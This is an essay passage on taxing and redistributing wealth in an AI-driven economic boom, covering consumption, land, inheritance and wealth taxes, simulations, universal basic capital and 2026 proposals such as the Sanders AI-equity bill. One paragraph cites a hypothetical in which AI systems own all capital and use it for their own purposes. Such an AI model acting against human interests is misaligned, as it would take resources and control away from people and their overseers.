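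Korinek and Lockwood propose first shifting towards taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. At a 25 percent rate, every dollar someone already owns buys a fifth less. Because the rate is the same whenever people spend, saving for later brings no tax advantage, and the tax does not discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes.

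In a takeoff, though, rich people might spend very little of what they earn. In the first year of the ten-year projection, households in the example economy earn 360 and spend only 78. The richest household owns 42 percent of the wealth but does only 19 percent of the spending. A consumption tax that took half of all spending would still provide 0.39 per household, about two-thirds of the old wage. But it would barely change who owned the capital, and it would never reach wealth that nobody spent.

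Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme version of this problem, in which AI systems own all the capital and use it for their own purposes. People would have to tax the capital itself, much as someone harvests a growing tree. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals people's yearly discount rate, usually put at around 4 percent. If people are less willing to shift spending over time and AI capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent. Such a tax would support people but leave the AI systems owning all the capital.

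Taxes on land avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response. But the revenue is limited because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income on the earlier estimate, which excludes the value that city land gets from being near other people. If output in the example grew tenfold, taxing away that entire 5 percent would provide 0.5 per household. That would replace most of the old wage, but it would not change who receives the other 95 percent of income or who owns the capital that earns it.

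Inheritance taxes do change who owns capital. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, because people care less about their heirs' money than about their own. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do. The weakness of an inheritance tax is that it comes only at death. In the projection, a single tax at the end of 30 years would have to take 77 percent of the richest fortune to undo its extra growth, and more if people lived much longer.

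Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring very rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as US foundations already must. If the government confiscated any of that minimum they did not spend, the rule would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit. It would directly slow the growth of the largest fortunes, though some owners would try to pass off investments as spending.

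### A simulated wealth tax

The computer scientist Leonard Wossnig tests several of these policies in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The model follows 2,000 households for 600 periods of roughly a year each, while machines take over nearly all tasks. Some households earn higher returns than others for long stretches, which makes wealth unequal. Rich households respond to a wealth tax by declaring less of their wealth and by moving about 2 percent of it abroad for each percentage point of tax.

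With no policy, the Gini coefficient for wealth ends at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58. A 1 percent wealth tax lowers it to 0.19 and a 2 percent tax lowers it to 0.15, but higher rates don't lower it further. Counting the wealth that households have moved abroad changes these figures by at most 0.01.

That is a far larger effect than a 2 percent levy has in the example economy, where the richest household keeps its growth advantage forever. In Wossnig's model, half of an unusually high return typically fades in about eight years, so the tax only has to counter temporary advantages. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether the rich would keep earning and saving more in a takeoff.

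There are other reasons to treat the 0.15 as a best case. The tax takes part of its revenue as company shares, valued at what the capital cost, with no loss from forced sales. Wossnig therefore calls the size of the effect an upper bound. The government also keeps those shares and eventually owns most of the capital, so part of the fall in the Gini comes from wealth leaving households altogether. When Wossnig adds the profits of a dominant AI company to the model, a 5 percent wealth tax lowers the Gini only from about 0.60 to about 0.54.

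The Gini of 0.60 applies when the AI's owners live in the country. If they live abroad, as they might in Britain's case, the Gini is about 0.54 even without a tax, because the country's figures no longer include the richest beneficiaries. But AI profits worth 13 percent of output leave the country every year, and the foreign owners use this money to buy local companies until they hold 69 percent of the country's capital. A domestic wealth tax cannot reach these owners. The next table shows what taxes at the source could do.

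| Policy towards foreign-owned AI | Foreign share of capital | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 69% | 0.54 |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 64% | 0.54 |
| 10% tax on AI revenue | 51% | 0.54 |
| 30% tax on AI profits leaving the country, paid to residents | 40% | 0.51 |

The Gini hardly changes from row to row, while the share of the country's capital that its residents and government own nearly doubles. A poor country that judged its policy by inequality among its own citizens would miss most of the policy's effect. The ownership figures are near one extreme because foreign owners in this version can spend their profits only on local assets. If they could spend them on the country's exports instead, they would buy fewer of its companies.

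### Compensating workers during the transition

As long as people earn most of their income from work, governments could tax the workers who gain from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups: those AI can replace, those who help build it, and those in neither group, such as nurses. As AI improves, the first group's wages fall, the second group's rise faster than output, and the third group's rise in line with output. Since total output grows, a tax on the workers who build AI could compensate those it displaces and still leave everyone better off.

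The tax rate a government needs depends on its goal. Suppose displaced workers' total pay falls from 30 to 20 while AI builders come to earn 40. Restoring the lost 10 requires a 25% tax on the builders' pay. If displaced workers' pay later falls to 10 but the builders earn 200, restoring the lost 20 requires only a 10% tax. A government that wants only to protect displaced workers' old living standard can therefore raise the tax at first and lower it later. A government that wants them to share equally in the growth has to keep raising the tax, because the gap in market wages keeps widening.

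Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, its early profits are too small to compensate everyone who loses out, so the government still has to tax the AI builders. Later, the profits alone are enough. This is a reason not to rely on a tax on AI profits in the first years. The model assumes that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes their wages, so it leaves out any output lost because these taxes discourage work. Its only capital is AI, which workers produce. The compensation payments would protect living standards, but they would change the distribution of wealth only if displaced workers could afford to save them.

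### Paying people or giving them assets

Growiec and colleagues compare cash payments with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the economy's capital. Of the policies they survey, only universal basic capital changes who owns the capital. Taxing capital and paying out the money equally can make incomes just as equal, but it leaves the capital with the same owners. Those owners have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy, whereas an ownership stake grows automatically with the capital.

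Suppose the government in the example takes a fifth of all company shares, worth 180, after they have tripled in price. If it puts them in equal personal accounts, the richest household's holdings fall from 41.7 to 34.3 percent of all wealth, and the bottom half's rise from 1.8 to 9.1 percent. If it keeps them in a public fund instead, the richest household still has 40.2 percent of household wealth and the bottom half has 1.9 percent. The fund could pay everyone the same dividends as the accounts would, but people would depend on future governments to keep paying them. Personal accounts would give people a stronger legal claim, though a government could also change the law governing the accounts.

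Either way, households must choose between income now and ownership later. Each household's account holds 1.8 and earns 0.54 in the first year at a 30 percent return, close to the old wage. If households spend all their returns each year, the accounts fall from 15 percent of all wealth to less than 2 percent in ten years, because everyone else's wealth keeps growing. If a household reinvests 70 percent of its returns, it receives only 0.16 in the first year, and its annual income from the account takes about seven years to pass 0.6. A household with no wages would need other income in the meantime.

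Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again, as it did with Russia's vouchers. But under this restriction, a family in financial trouble could not use its largest asset. A government could partly address this by combining locked accounts with a cash payment.

Accounts for children are a small version of the same idea. Under a 2025 US law, the government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 30 percent annual return, that would become about $112,000 in 18 years. But the deposit is less than 0.2 percent of average US household wealth, which is roughly $570,000 per person. High returns across the whole market would not change that proportion, because other people's investments would grow too.

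### Proposals in 2026

The largest American proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a new public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The bill would apply to AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $200 million and give the government equal representation on their boards (Yang, Wallstreetcn, 2026). The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, enough for a first yearly dividend of about $1,000 per person (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). The plan also includes money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

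Seven trillion dollars is only 3.6 percent of US household wealth. If households own these companies in the same proportions as they own company shares in general, the fund would lower the top 1 percent's share of household wealth from 32.5 to about 32 percent. Dividing the shares equally among individuals would lower it to about 31 percent and raise the bottom half's share from 2.3 to about 4 percent. The effect could become much larger if AI companies grew faster than everything else. It would also be larger if the very rich own a greater share of these companies than of others, which is likely.

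In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the plan would give the government major control over these companies and a reason never to let them fail. This is a serious problem if voters come to depend on the dividend, because the government would also regulate the companies that pay it. Non-voting shares would reduce political control, but the government would still want the companies to be profitable. Spreading the fund across the whole stock market would reduce both problems but give the public a smaller stake in AI.

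A one-time tax also misses companies that do not exist yet. If a new company displaced today's leaders, the fund would lose money along with other shareholders. The government could repeat the tax, but investors who expected this would put less money into new companies. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood consider surprise taxes on existing wealth impractical and prefer that governments build up ownership stakes early. Buying shares at market prices would not deter investors, but the government would have to raise the money first and would miss gains already in the price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would give the public part-ownership of generative AI companies.

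California's proposed billionaire tax, another one-time measure, would take 5 percent of the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Opponents, including Governor Gavin Newsom, argued that it would drive rich people and their future tax payments out of the state. Basing the tax on residence on a past date makes it harder to escape, but people could still leave because they fear another one. A single 5 percent tax would also do little about growing inequality in a takeoff. In the example, the richest household would regain its old lead in about a year.

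Other proposals would tax the use of AI. Wossnig describes several, including the investor Mark Cuban's charge on each token (a small piece of text that an AI model processes) and a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI use, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The writer Dave Friedman objects to a token charge because AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could shrink their tax bill without changing what they do. He also notes that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge that starts at a tenth of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. A percentage tax on revenue avoids both problems, though customers could still switch to foreign models if the tax covered only domestic companies.

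Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on AI software to stop working in the long run, once most income goes to the owners of chips and robots instead. They discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project under which governments would limit how many chips and robots companies could build, auction permits for them and pay the proceeds to citizens. This would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because companies would have to pay before building anything. But companies would still own the chips and robots, and the limit would only work if the main countries agreed to it and could check that nobody was secretly building more.
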